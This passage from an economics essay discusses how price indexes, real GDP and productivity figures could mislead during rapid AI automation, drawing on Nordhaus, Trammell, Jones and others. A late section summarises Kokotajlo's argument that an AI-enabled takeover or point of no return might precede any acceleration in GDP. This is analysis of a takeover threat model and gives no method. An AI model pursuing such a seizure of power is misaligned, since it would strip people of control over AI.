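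Of the indicators that stayed valid, hours of work are the least safe to carry over to an AI transition. They were informative in 1943 because factories could not produce much more without people working longer. If machines can do the work alone, hours may fall while output soars, and hours will then be a poor measure of production. The goods may also change, which would make prices harder to compare. A loaf of bread stayed the same kind of loaf through Germany's hyperinflation, so anyone with a stable currency could have compared its price before and after.

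## What failed when products became digital

Most products change over time, and digital ones change fastest. Phones gain better cameras, and overnight updates alter software that people already own. Many popular digital services are also free. Statisticians have methods for both improving products and free ones, but the methods for free products are newer and much less settled.

### The price of a lamp and the price of light

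In the mid-1990s the economist William Nordhaus reconstructed the price of artificial light over two centuries. Light suits this exercise well because people wanted it for much the same reason throughout, to see after dark, even though the devices that supplied it changed completely.

He first worked out how much light each device gives for the energy it uses. Light output is measured in lumens, and an ordinary 60-watt bulb gives 860. Human Progress' *Lighting Costs Near Nothing Now* lists some of his figures.

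| Device | Lumens per watt | Relative to a whale-oil lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Whale-oil lamp | 0.13 | 1 |
| Early town gas lamp | 0.25 | 1.8 |
| Electric filament bulb, 1883 | 2.6 | 19 |
| Electric filament bulb, 1990 | 14.2 | 105 |
| Compact fluorescent bulb, 1992 | 68.3 | 507 |

Dividing the price of a unit of energy by the light it yields gives the price of a lumen-hour. If energy costs three times as much but each unit yields 507 times as much light, the price of light falls to 3/507, or 0.6%, of what it was.

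Nordhaus then compared his series with the one a GDP statistician would produce from the prices of the things people bought to make light. The Economist's *The trouble with GDP* (2016) reports that the price of light rose three- to fivefold between 1800 and 1992 by the statistician's method. Bresnahan and Gordon's *Introduction to "The Economics of New Goods"* (1996) reports that it fell to one three-hundredth of its starting level by Nordhaus's method. Even using the threefold rise, the two results differ by a factor of 900, or 3.6% a year over 192 years.

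This can happen even when every recorded price is correct. Bresnahan and Gordon explain that when a new lamp replaces an old one in the American consumer price index, the compilers treat the whole price difference as a difference in quality. If the new lamp costs twice as much and gives ten times the light for the same running costs, the index shows no change, although each unit of light costs far less.

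British data show a similar fall. *The Long Run Demand for Lighting* (Fouquet and Pearson, 2015) reports that the real price of lighting fell 3,000-fold between 1800 and 2000, while total consumption rose 40,000-fold. Real spending on light therefore rose only about thirteenfold (40,000/3,000), so anyone using spending to measure the quantity of light would have missed nearly all of the increase.

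Nordhaus then estimated how errors of this kind might affect the whole record of wages, though his evidence for this was weaker. Official figures show real wages rising 13-fold from 1800 to 1992. With his guesses at the bias for other goods, the rise becomes 40-fold or even 190-fold. Given an American disposable income of $17,200 a head in 1991, the larger figure implies about $90 a head in 1800, in 1991 dollars. Bresnahan and Gordon find these results hard to believe. They point out that tastes change and that extra lumens are worth less and less to someone who already has plenty. Light also has a natural physical unit, which most services lack.

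### Matched models, hedonic indexes and the Boskin Commission

Statisticians usually track the prices of a changing range of products with a matched-model index. They record the price of each exact model, record it again a month later, and average the changes across models. A new model therefore affects the index only from its second month.

This holds quality constant and can work well if competition pushes down the prices of old models. Suppose a processor sells for $100 and its maker launches one twice as fast, also for $100. If the maker has to cut the old one to $60 to sell it, the index records a 40% fall. If the maker leaves the old list price at $100 and sells very few, the index records no change. *Breaking Moore's Law Does Not Compute* describes how the economists David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel concluded that official figures for computer chips were wrong for this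 reason.

A hedonic index instead estimates what buyers pay for quality. In a simple version the statistician fits the equation

ln p = a + b × q + d(t)

to the prices of many models at different dates. Here p is the price, q a measure of quality such as processor speed, b the effect of quality on the log price, and d(t) a separate term for each period. Between periods 0 and 1, the price at unchanged quality is multiplied by e^(d(1) − d(0)).

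The measured fall in AI prices depends heavily on the method. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) applies matched-model and hedonic methods to the list prices of text and code models from January 2025 to July 2026. The matched-model index fell by about 7% a year, while the main hedonic index fell by about 40% a year because new models arrived with more ability at similar prices. The 95% interval for the hedonic estimate is wide, from roughly 10% to 59%.

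Zhu's measure of quality combines benchmark scores, and some of the questions may have leaked into the models' training data. Leaving out six suspect benchmarks hardly changed the ranking of models, but it removed more than half of the estimated price decline under two of three statistical treatments. A hedonic index depends on how much better one model is than another, so a correct ranking is not enough. Zhu also found that the evidence did not establish a fall in the quality-adjusted price of a completed task, as opposed to the price per token, the small unit of text that suppliers charge for.

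Hedonic methods work poorly when a product gains wholly new features. They also need frequent updating, and The Economist notes that agencies apply them to only a small fraction of prices. American statisticians long thought them unsuitable for smartphones, whose relevant features kept changing, and did not start using them for these products until 2018.

Price indexes can also add new kinds of product years late. The American consumer price index added the car in 1935 and the video recorder in 1987, about a decade after video recorders began selling in volume. Prices often fall fastest early in a product's life, so an index that adds the product late misses those falls.

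In 1996 a US Senate commission led by the economist Michael Boskin estimated that the consumer price index overstated the rise in the cost of living by 1.1 percentage points a year. Quality change and new products accounted for 0.6 points, and most of the rest came from consumers switching to cheaper goods and shops. Broda and Weinstein later found that failing to account for products entering and leaving the market overstated the rise by 0.8 points a year in a large part of the economy.

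These small errors accumulate. According to The Economist, official figures showed that the median American household's real income was barely higher in 2014 than 25 years earlier. Correcting for an overstatement of inflation of 0.6 points a year over that period would turn no growth into a gain of about 16%. The correction was also politically difficult, because many benefits and parts of the tax code were tied to the index. Bresnahan and Gordon cite an estimate that cutting measured inflation by one point would reduce federal deficits by $634 billion between 1996 and 2005.

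### What people would accept to give up Facebook

Better deflators cannot capture the value of a free service, because zero spending divided by any price index is still zero. To value such services, economists use consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to its buyer and what the buyer pays. Someone who would have paid $50 for a map that costs $8 has a surplus of $42. If an equally good free map on a phone replaces it, spending falls by $8 and the surplus rises to $50.

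In *GDP-B* (the B stands for benefits), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2023) propose adding such benefits to GDP. In one experiment, they offered each of 2,885 American Facebook users one of twelve sums between $1 and $1,000, chosen at random, to give up the service for a month. The researchers told participants that they would carry out one in every 200 choices, and they could check online whether the person had stayed off Facebook. This gave people a reason to answer honestly.

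The median user's price, estimated from a curve fitted to the answers, was $42.17 a month, with a 95% interval of $32.53 to $54.47. That is $506 a year per user, or $102 billion for 202 million American users in 2017. Simply adding this amount to national income raises average growth between 2003 and 2017 by 0.05 percentage points a year.

A second method, which also estimates the price at which nobody would have used Facebook, gives 0.11 points. That price is hard to determine. Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out the $1 and $1,000 offers when they estimated it, and including them raises the estimated total benefit from $231 billion to $1,013 billion.

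The experiment has other weaknesses. Multiplying the value of one month by twelve gives only a guess at the value of a year. Each participant considered leaving while friends stayed, which is a different loss from everyone leaving at once. People may also demand payment to give up something that does them little good. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Americans to deactivate Facebook for four weeks and found that their reported well-being rose slightly.

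A broader objection is that GDP-B mixes two kinds of valuation. It adds the full value of Facebook to a total that counts bread and water at their market prices, which leave out most of what they are worth to buyers. GDP-B is therefore more useful as a separate account of free services than as a corrected GDP, and its developers suggest publishing it alongside the official accounts.

The same method gives a large but uncertain estimate of AI's value. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked 1,908 American users in March 2026 whether they would give up AI chatbots for a month, this time without enforcing the choice. The mean valuation was $124.50 and the median about $11. They used the mean to estimate a benefit of $172 billion a year, but the median would give about $16 billion.

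A total should be calculated from the mean, but this total depends heavily on users with very high valuations. Twelve per cent refused the highest offer, $500, and the calculation counts no value above that amount. The Facebook total used the median, so the two totals are not comparable. Repeating the survey could still show whether the value is rising, if the respondents remain similar.

### When the Irish economy grew by a quarter

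In July 2016 Ireland's Central Statistics Office announced that real GDP had grown by 26.3% in 2015. Later revisions left the figure at around a quarter. Employment rose by only 2% to 3%. Most of the jump came from multinationals moving intangible assets, such as patents, to their Irish subsidiaries. Income from those assets then counted as Irish production, even when the work and the customers were abroad.

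Accountants' standard correction for foreign ownership was gross national income (GNI), which starts from GDP and subtracts income that belongs to foreigners. In Ireland it subtracted too little, because GDP and GNI are both gross measures, meaning that they do not subtract depreciation, the annual loss in an asset's value.

Suppose a foreign company moves a patent worth €100 billion to Ireland. The patent earns €12 billion a year from abroad and loses €10 billion a year in value, leaving a profit of €2 billion. Ireland taxes the profit at 12.5%, which yields €0.25 billion, and the other €1.75 billion belongs to the foreign owner. GDP rises by €12 billion and GNI by €10.25 billion, although Irish residents have gained only the tax.

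A review group under Philip Lane, then governor of Ireland's central bank, recommended a modified measure, GNI*. GNI* also subtracts depreciation on the relocated intellectual property and on aircraft owned by leasing companies, and the retained profits of companies that had moved only their headquarters to Ireland. In the example, GNI* rises by €0.25 billion.

When Ireland's statistics office first published GNI* in 2017, it put the 2016 figure at about €189 billion, compared with GDP of about €276 billion. Government debt was 73% of GDP but 106% of GNI*, so a lender relying on GDP would have thought Ireland's finances much safer than they were. The statisticians could correct GDP because they could identify a few large assets and companies that distorted it. GNI* is less useful for comparing Ireland with other countries, which do not usually publish it.

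### Did bad measurement cause the productivity slowdown?

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Labour productivity, or output per hour of work, did accelerate in the United States in the mid-1990s, growing by about 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004. But growth slowed to about 1.3% a year in the decade after, just as smartphones, search engines and social networks spread. This gave reason to suspect that the statistics were missing the benefits.

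But mismeasurement can explain the slowdown only if the error grew by about 1.5 percentage points between the two periods. If the official figures had missed one point of growth in both periods, the true rates would have been 3.8% and 2.3%, and the slowdown would still have been 1.5 points.

In *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* (2016), David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf tested whether measurement errors explained the slowdown in US labour productivity after 2004. They found large errors in the measured prices of computing equipment, and some were getting worse. But the United States made more of that equipment domestically before 2004, so the errors had hidden more output growth in the earlier period. Correcting them made the slowdown slightly larger. The economists also argued that free services mostly help people get more from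 their leisure, which raises well-being without making firms more productive.

Chad Syverson, in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017), calculated how much output would have to be missing from the statistics to explain the slowdown. If productivity had kept growing at its earlier rate, American output in 2015 would have been about $3 trillion higher, or more than $9,000 a person. The largest estimate of the internet's benefits that he drew from earlier research was well under $1 trillion. Productivity had also slowed in dozens of countries, and the size of the slowdown was unrelated to how much digital technology they used or made.

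The Facebook experiment supports his conclusion. If each service added 0.05 to 0.11 points a year, closing a gap of 1.5 points would take between 14 and 30 services as valuable as Facebook, all of them new since 2004. Other methods give larger figures. The Economist cites an estimate by Erik Brynjolfsson and Joo Hee Oh, based on the time people spend online, that free internet products added 0.74% a year between 2007 and 2011. That is still only half the gap, and part of the online time presumably replaced television, which had also been free to many viewers.

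So most of the slowdown was probably real, which is a strong reason not to blame bad measurement whenever AI improves quickly and a productivity figure stays flat. Firms may not have reorganised yet, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues themselves expect this to delay the gains from adopting a technology like AI. Anyone who suspects a measurement error should work out how much output would have to be missing, and whether the error has grown, before rejecting the figure.

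### AI in the national accounts

The 2025 System of National Accounts, the latest international rules for measuring GDP, makes AI a distinct type of software and treats data as an asset, which should make investment in AI easier to see. *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) explains that the rules value data mainly by what it cost to produce. But the value of training data depends on what AI systems can do with it, so a better model can raise the data's value without changing what it cost to produce.

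Free use is the most familiar measurement gap. Coyle and Poquiz cite figures from 2025 that put OpenAI's paying subscribers at 15.5 million, out of an estimated 400 million weekly users. Household spending data leave out almost everything the other 96% receive.

When firms buy AI as an intermediate input, GDP properly excludes it, but it is hard to find out which industries use it and how much. Statistical agencies usually combine AI services with other software, and some AI is built into office programs that firms already had. Two British surveys, from 2023 and 2024, found that 20% and 19% of firms were using or testing AI. The agreement is encouraging, but the surveys count a firm that tries a chatbot once the same as one that runs its whole customer service on AI.

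Computing creates a location problem similar to Ireland's. A customer in one country may use a model that belongs to a company in another and runs in a data centre in a third. The electricity use appears where the data centre is, while the profit may appear wherever the company keeps its intellectual property. Coyle and Poquiz recommend more detailed trade statistics and tables that trace inputs across borders.

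Changes in how people work are harder to record. Coyle and Poquiz compare AI with steam power. Tables of inputs and outputs would have shown more engines and more cotton, but not the rise of the factory. A newspaper might replace junior writers with AI and keep its editors, whose occupation code would stay the same even though their work had changed. Statisticians often value public services at cost, so an office that uses AI to handle the same applications for half the money could appear to produce half as much.

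Coyle and Poquiz list these gaps but do not estimate how much output is missing, so their work is not evidence that mismeasurement is hiding an AI boom. They suggest measuring how long tasks take and how people spend their time, which would at least reveal changes that spending figures miss. Existing time-use surveys are infrequent and coarse, and Coyle and Poquiz hope that technology companies will share their own usage data. Those companies have an interest in how productive their products appear, so statistical agencies would need a way to check the data. The economist Philip Trammell argues that even better measurement cannot repair real GDP.

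## Reading real GDP and productivity during rapid automation

Better price surveys would have reduced most of the errors in the wartime and digital cases. But Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, argues that even a statistical office that knew every price and quantity at every moment would not have a dependable measure of prosperity or of technological progress. His argument starts from the way statisticians calculate growth.

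### Adding computers to oranges

Real GDP growth is a weighted average. Statisticians take the growth in the quantity of each good and weight it by the good's share of spending:

g = σ₁g₁ + σ₂g₂ + … + σₙgₙ.

Here gᵢ is the growth rate of good i's quantity, σᵢ is its share of spending, and the shares add up to 1. If a good accounts for 20% of spending, producing 1% more of it adds 0.2% to real GDP.

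The weights depend on prices, and prices change. Until 1996 the United States valued every year's output at the prices of a single base year. Jones (2002), in *Using Chain-Weighted NIPA Data*, uses an economy that makes only computers and oranges to show the problem with this method. People always spend half their income on each. Computer output grows 10% a year and orange output stays the same, so computers keep getting cheaper relative to oranges. At fixed prices, computers make up a growing share of measured output, and GDP growth drifts towards 10%. Chain weighting updates the prices every year, so computers always get half the weight.

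| Growth during | At the prices of the starting year | Chain-weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 5.0% | about 5% |
| Year 11 | 7.2% | about 5% |
| Year 26 | 9.2% | about 5% |
| Year 51 | 9.9% | about 5% |

The American version calculates growth between neighbouring years twice, once at the earlier year's prices (L) and once at the later year's (P). It uses √(L × P) as the growth factor for that year and multiplies the yearly factors together to make a series. Growth measured at a single fixed year's prices can depend heavily on the year chosen. *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data* (Whelan, 2000) puts American growth in 1998 at 4.5% at 1995 prices, 18.8% at 1980 prices and 37.4% at 1970 prices. The chained figure was just under 4%.

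Chained figures make it hard to isolate AI's contribution because the parts do not add up to the whole. Subtracting real computer output from real GDP, for example, does not give the output of everything else. Whelan describes this subtraction as a common mistake, and it makes growth in the rest of the economy look slower than it was. Jones adds that the ratio of real equipment and software investment to real GDP could one day exceed 1. A valid measure of AI's share of investment therefore divides AI investment by total investment, both in current dollars.

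### Fifteenfold growth or a doubling

The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron encountered the base-year problem in 1951, when he valued Soviet machinery at American prices. *A Critique of CIA Estimates of Soviet Performance from the Gerschenkron Perspective* (Dikhanov, 1999) reports what he found when he studied American machinery in similar detail. Between 1899 and 1939, American machinery output rose more than fifteenfold at 1899 prices but only doubled at 1939 prices. Output grew most for the machines whose prices fell most, and early prices give those machines a large weight. Growth therefore looks faster at the first year's prices than at the last year's, which economists call the Gerschenkron effect.

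Soviet machinery is another example. *Soviet Industrial Production, 1928 to 1955* (Harrison, 2000) gives the economist Richard Moorsteen's estimates for civilian machinery in 1937, with 1927/28 as 100.

| Prices used | Output in 1937 |
|---|---|
| 1928 | 1,792 |
| 1937 | 889 |
| 1955 | 550 |

The official Soviet figure, which also covered military machinery, was 1,100. That falls inside the range an independent scholar got just by changing the price year, even though Western economists generally suspected Soviet statistics of exaggeration. Much of the gap between price years came from tractors and motor vehicles, whose prices fell by more than half while their share of machinery output by value rose from 1% to 37%.

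Gerschenkron saw nothing meaningful in averaging two numbers as far apart as his. Chain weighting also averages, but only between neighbouring years, when growth at the old prices (L) and growth at the new prices (P) are usually close. In a fast enough transition, they would be far apart even between neighbouring years. If half of all spending goes on AI services, and within a year their price falls by 90% while their quantity rises tenfold, then output grows 5.5-fold at the old prices and 1.8-fold at the new ones. The official method, which averages the two, would give 3.2-fold growth. Statisticians could shorten the links to a quarter or a month, provided they could collect prices that often. Publishing L and P alongside the average would also help, because readers could see from a wide gap that the single growth rate had become largely a matter of convention.

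### Why the order of arrival matters

Shorter links would not answer Trammell. His central premise concerns what people buy as they get richer.

Economists call preferences homothetic when the balance of someone's shopping depends on prices but never on income. If such a person's income doubles, they buy twice as much of everything and every share stays the same. If everybody had the same homothetic preferences, real consumption would be a sound index. Buyers adjust their purchases until relative prices match relative marginal utilities, a good's marginal utility being the extra satisfaction from one more unit of it. Each good's share of spending then equals Uᵢxᵢ/U, where xᵢ is the quantity, Uᵢ the marginal utility and U an overall index of satisfaction that doubles when all quantities double. The weighted average becomes

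g = Σ (Uᵢxᵢ/U) gᵢ = growth rate of U.

U depends only on the quantities people have now, so the route by which they got there makes no difference.

In reality, spending shares depend on how much people already have. A billionaire spends a smaller share of his budget on basic calories than a starving person does. This makes measured growth depend on the order of events. For example, let satisfaction be ln x₁ + x₂, so that each doubling of good 1 adds a fixed amount, as does each extra unit of good 2. Spending on good 1 is then always worth exactly one unit of good 2, and its share of spending is 1/(1 + x₂). Two countries each start with one unit of each good and end with two units of good 1 and three of good 2.

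| | First step | Second step | Final real GDP (start = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | Good 1 doubles: × 1.41 | Good 2 triples: × 2 | 283 |
| Country B | Good 2 triples: × 2 | Good 1 doubles: × 1.19 | 238 |

The inhabitants of countries A and B have identical possessions, but country A's real GDP has grown to a level 19% above country B's. This is because output of good 1 doubled in country A while the good was half of spending, but in country B only after its share had fallen to a quarter.

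In Trammell's example, food output grows 5% a year. Then somebody invents the string quartet, and output of quartets grows only 1% a year. People are better off because they have as much food as before and music as well. But as food becomes plentiful, a growing share of spending goes to quartets, and GDP growth falls towards 1%. If the quartets later disappeared, real GDP would fall further. It would end up lower than if quartets had never been invented, even though people would have the same amount of food in both cases.

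### A good that doubles every year and barely counts

The next premise is that new goods may grow more slowly than old ones. Trammell argues that researchers have to divide their effort among more products, and that makers of a new product start small and often learn to produce it cheaply only by producing it. Neither reason guarantees slower growth, and he accepts that some recent inventions, such as semiconductors, have grown much faster than old goods such as musical performances.

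The last premise is that full automation would bring new goods as well as more of the old ones. *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (Trammell, 2025) works through an example with the same ln x₁ + x₂ preferences and a fixed population.

At first only good 1 exists, and its output grows 2% a year. When output reaches one unit per person, a breakthrough automates all production and makes good 2 possible. For the next 14 years, productivity grows 30% a year in both industries. With continuous compounding, capacity reaches e^(0.3 × 14), or about 67 units per person. People still want only one unit of good 1, because a second would benefit them less than a unit of good 2, so the other 66 units are good 2. GDP has grown 30% a year since the breakthrough, as expected.

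After year 14, productivity in good 2 stops growing, while productivity in good 1 grows by 100% a year. Each time the quantity of good 1 doubles, its marginal utility and its price halve, so spending on it does not change. It remains 1/67 of all spending, and GDP growth is

100% × 1/67 = 1.5% a year.

Without good 2, the official figure would have been 100%. Good 2 makes nobody in the example worse off, and it accounts for most of what they consume.

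The 1.5% growth rate is still a fair measure of how much this year's extra output is worth to consumers relative to what they already had, though it is a very bad measure of how fast the machines are improving. By the example's own measure of satisfaction, the yearly gain after year 14 is the same with or without good 2. That gain is a smaller percentage in the case where people already have more.

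Karthik Tadepalli, commenting on the 2025 post, doubted that new goods would stall like this if machines made them too. Trammell replied that they need not stall. His 2026 essay has a model in which every good eventually becomes free. Goods are numbered by the date on which they become free, and satisfaction from each one has a ceiling. People spend their money on goods that are close to becoming free. For a good with i years to go, where i is between 0 and 1, the spending share is −4i ln i and output grows at a rate of −1/(i ln i). The product of the two is always 4, so GDP grows at a constant 400% a year although output of each good accelerates without limit. The specific figure of 400% has no significance. Trammell compares the process to books: anyone can open unlimited digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* for free, and readers spend their money on new titles.

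Trammell concludes from these premises that GDP growth is only weakly related to prosperity across possible futures. He accepts that GDP tracks prosperity well between countries in the same year, between nearby years in one country, and between distant decades in one country. He thinks people wrongly infer that it also works for comparisons between technologies that might or might not arrive. This matters for forecasting, because a forecaster who asks how fast GDP will grow in 2046 is choosing among possible futures.

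### Is this Baumol's cost disease?

The economist William Baumol's cost disease is an older explanation of how slow sectors hold back growth. If productivity rises quickly in most industries but not in a few, and people don't regard the products as substitutes, the slow industries take up a growing share of total spending. If output of automated goods grows 30% a year and output of hand-made goods doesn't grow, GDP grows 24% a year while automated goods are 80% of spending, but only 3% once they fall to 10%.

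People who discuss AI usually apply this to work that only humans can do, such as making craft goods. A natural objection is that few such goods seem important enough to hold back a whole economy. Trammell argues that new goods could hold it back even with no human-only work left.

Jess Riedel commented under the 2025 post that its example is still basically the Baumol effect. Riedel rebuilt the example with good 2 available from the start. Nobody buys it at first, because good 1 is still scarce and therefore worth more. Once good 1 is plentiful, people switch to good 2, and growth falls towards good 2's rate without any change in technology. People's preferences cause the slowdown, which requires neither automation nor a new good. Riedel concluded that the past is a reasonable guide, because economies have always shifted towards goods that people want once they have enough of the others,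 and there is no particular reason for the next such shift to coincide with AI.

Trammell accepted the label and changed his title to make clear that the argument depends on new goods, but he still disagreed about timing. He argued that a technology that automates everything probably also changes which products exist, so it would be no coincidence if both happened together. And at 30% growth, an economy soon becomes hundreds of times larger, which leaves a lot of room for tastes to change along the way. Riedel thought only fairly extreme assumptions would make the period after full automation crucially different.

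Riedel's position seems the better default for the first few years, when people will still mostly buy things that exist now. Trammell's becomes stronger as the economy becomes less like any in the historical record. The two positions also differ less in practice than the argument suggests, since Trammell says he would be surprised if new goods alone outweighed the direct boost from automation, and notes that fast-growing new goods would add to that boost.

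### Smooth curves as evidence

American real GDP rose fairly steadily through a succession of new technologies, but *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth (2021), disputes the argument that AI should therefore also arrive without a jump. When a good becomes drastically cheaper, a calculation using later prices gives it very little weight, so the GDP curve mostly reflects goods that did not get cheaper. After a huge jump in AI, goods that AI had not transformed, such as paintings by old masters, would dominate the calculation.

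Readers raised two good objections in the discussion of Wentworth's post. The first was that official American figures are chained, so they do not value 1960 output at today's prices. The second was that the weights are right. Wine made in 2058 cannot be bought today at any price but will be affordable in 2058, and nobody would call that infinite fall in price a revolution. Real GDP weights each good as buyers do at the time, which over short periods is a sensible measure of what the change is worth to them. Wentworth replied that he was using GDP to learn about technology, not to measure value to consumers, and that the falling weights are a problem for that purpose.

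Both sides can be right, because one is concerned with consumers' gains and the other with technical capability. A smooth GDP curve is decent evidence that consumers' gains have been smooth, but poor evidence that technical capability has grown smoothly. Wentworth's alternative is to value today's output at 1960 prices to see how strange the present would look to someone from 1960. This doesn't work well either. Trammell points out that if somebody invented a very cheap way to make caviar and a car that ran on it, GDP at old prices might rise enormously while the world looked much as it does now.

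### How fast measured growth could become

The case for explosive growth is that robots could build more robots. Let K be the number of robots, A the number of new robots each can build in a year, and s the share of output that people reinvest. The economy adds sAK robots a year, so the robot population grows at the rate sA. If a robot can build one copy of itself a year and people reinvest half of output, growth is 50% a year, even without new inventions. Growth accelerates if A rises.

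Trammell uses biology to get a rough idea of how high A could go. An octopus can multiply about 250,000-fold in a year, and robots with a long, specialised supply chain might multiply faster than an animal that has to build each offspring by itself. He also considers the argument that machines working a hundred times as fast as people could fit a thousand years of economic history into ten. He finds both arguments powerful but not conclusive. The octopus calculation gives real GDP growth only if preferences are homothetic, and the speed-up argument assumes that machines would follow the same path as people, only faster. Some research steps may also have to happen one after another.

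His forecast reflects all this. If everything is automated, his central case is a peak growth rate six or seven orders of magnitude above today's (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten). The middle half of his probability runs from one order of magnitude to twelve. He puts the chance at about one in three that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches, historical artefacts or the human touch, holds growth down permanently before it has risen tenfold. The chance that growth never exceeds ten times its present rate is then

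1/3 + (1/4 × 2/3) = 1/2.

So his median is a peak growth rate about ten times today's, or roughly 30% a year if today's is 3%. That would still multiply output about a thousandfold in 25 years. He makes clear that the numbers are informal judgements, but their spread is informative because he expects radical automation and yet cannot narrow its effect on GDP to within eleven orders of magnitude. Some of the uncertainty comes from how GDP is calculated. For example, banning beach rentals would remove a slow-growing item from the average, which could raise measured growth while making people worse off.

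### The fifty-cent will

Trammell's problem would remain even if the data were perfect. *AI Dark Output* (2026), by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip and AI industries, is about flaws in the data. It uses the term "dark output" for AI work that has economic value but that national accounts miss or badly distort. Some of it replaces work that people used to do. The rest is new work, such as a literature review before every meeting, which nobody would have commissioned at the old price.

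Its main example is a simple legal document. Nobody counts units of legal advice, so statisticians divide lawyers' receipts by a price index. The price of a basic will fell from $400 to $150 over about 30 years, roughly 3% a year, and the index missed even this gradual decline. AI might cut the price to $0.50. If 1,000 households switch, their spending falls from $150,000 to $500. As with the translation ministry, a deflator that missed the 300-fold price fall would show output falling 99.7% when it had not changed. The index might even rise, as the ministry's survey price did, once only the expensive jobs are left.

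A price index would measure this correctly only under fairly demanding conditions. The AI will must have its own price, which it doesn't have when it is part of a general subscription. Compilers must include the new supplier quickly. They must also treat the two wills as the same product, which they did not do with old and new lamps. This last step requires judgement, because if the AI version is worth only half as much to a household, the true fall in price is 150-fold. Counting valid wills would avoid part of the difficulty, much as counting screws does.

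SemiAnalysis overstates the effect on GDP in one of its examples. A firm replaces a $10,000 outside personnel service by doing the work itself with $10 of AI, and SemiAnalysis concludes that GDP falls by $9,990. But the service was an intermediate input, which GDP excludes. If the firm sells the same goods at the same prices, its own value added rises by $9,990 and total GDP does not change. If it passes the saving on to customers, real GDP will rise, provided the price index for its products is accurate. Industry figures would still mislead, because they would show a shrinking personnel industry and an unexplained rise in the firm's productivity. For total GDP, dark output is mainly a problem for services that households, governments or foreigners buy directly.

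Valuing new work at its old price can also exaggerate its worth. Suppose a literature review once cost $2,000 and now costs $2, and a person who bought none at the old price now orders fifty a year. Each review is presumably worth less than $2,000 to them, so the fifty together are worth less than $100,000.

SemiAnalysis sells subscribers research that includes a Dark Output Monitor, so it has a commercial interest in the problem seeming large. Its headline figure, about $1.5 trillion, is the labour cost of tasks that current AI could plausibly take over or assist with. SemiAnalysis says this figure measures exposed labour, not missing output, and that most of its evidence so far suggests AI is helping workers rather than replacing them. The concept identifies a real fault in the accounts, but nobody has yet used it to measure how much output they miss.

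### What productivity figures inherit

Productivity figures start from real GDP, so both problems carry over. Total factor productivity (TFP), which economists often use as a measure of technical progress, is the growth left over after they subtract the contributions of capital and labour:

TFP growth = g − αk − (1 − α)l.

Here k and l are the growth rates of capital and labour, and α is capital's share of income. If a faulty deflator lowers measured g by two percentage points, it lowers measured TFP growth by two points as well. Measuring capital also requires a deflator, and if statisticians miss a fall in the price of AI chips, they will underestimate k. This raises measured TFP growth and may hide part of the first error, so the TFP figure can look plausible even when both deflators are wrong.

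Output per person has the same dependence on order. In the two-good example the population is fixed, so output per person grows 1.5% a year while machines in the older industry become twice as productive every year. Broader welfare measures that include real GDP or consumption, such as the human development index, have the same flaw, and so would GDP-B. Labour productivity has a further weakness under full automation, because it rises towards infinity as hours worked approach zero, whatever happens to output.

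### Could the decisive events come first?

Some readers expect faster GDP growth to warn them when AI is about to become dangerous or politically decisive. Kokotajlo (2020) argues in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that this warning may come too late. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra had defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it wherever it was profitable. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had described a slow transition as one in which world output doubles within four years before it first doubles within one year.

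Daniel Kokotajlo focuses on what he calls the point of no return, the time when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. AI progress would cause both faster growth and the point of no return, but they might require different AI abilities and follow them after different delays. To speed up the world economy, companies have to design products, build factories and make AI cheaper than the workers it replaces. A political takeover might need only one very capable system, even if it cost a million dollars a day to run. Governments might also keep their best systems off the market, or AI-driven persuasion might damage public debate before it had much effect on output.

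He offers colonial history as a precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, while world output was apparently still on its old trend. Growth did not pick up much until about 1850. The comparison shows that power can shift long before world GDP growth speeds up. It is weaker evidence about AI, because the conquerors did not depend on a technology that could also automate most work. Figures for world output in 1700 are also later reconstructions, too rough to rule out a modest change.

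In a later review of his own post, Kokotajlo reports that Christiano still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return. Christiano argued that AI products would have much shorter development cycles than earlier products, so companies could deploy each generation and raise output in the months or years before a substantially better one appeared. He also objected to the historical comparison, and Kokotajlo takes this objection seriously. Kokotajlo thinks the point of no return will probably come first, but he never claimed to be certain.

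Whether the point of no return comes before GDP growth accelerates depends largely on how quickly businesses adopt AI compared with how quickly a few actors could use it to gain power, and neither side has measured that. But a plausible chance that the point of no return comes first is enough to make steady GDP growth poor reassurance, and reporting delays make it poorer. Accelerating growth would still be informative, since Kokotajlo himself finds it hard to think of anything other than AI that could cause it within twenty years.

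### What real GDP can still answer

Real GDP remains useful for spotting recessions. Over a few quarters, the range of goods hardly changes, and output moves mainly because people gain or lose work. Automation could cause a false alarm, though, because a collapse in the price of AI-drafted wills and similar services could look like a fall in output. In a real recession, sales would usually also fall in trades that AI hardly affects, such as restaurants and plumbing, so a reader can check those.

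Comparisons between countries in the same year should also hold up reasonably well, as long as the countries buy similar goods and statisticians value them at common prices. Nominal GDP still indicates how much money a government can tax to service its debts. Trammell tentatively suggests that real GDP growth may also be a tolerable guide to how fast people feel the world is changing, if their attention follows their spending, and that this feeling can reasonably depend on the order of events.

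For other purposes, Trammell would choose different indicators, such as energy use to measure the physical scale of activity, or a combination of interest rates and what people will pay to reduce their risk of death to measure how well off they are. He also wants governments to agree in advance on policies that take effect when an economic indicator crosses a set level, because legislatures may respond too slowly during a rapid transition. If that indicator were real GDP growth, slow-growing new goods could keep the average below the set level while machines took over most existing work, and the policy would never take effect.

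## Reading jobs, wages, income shares and interest rates

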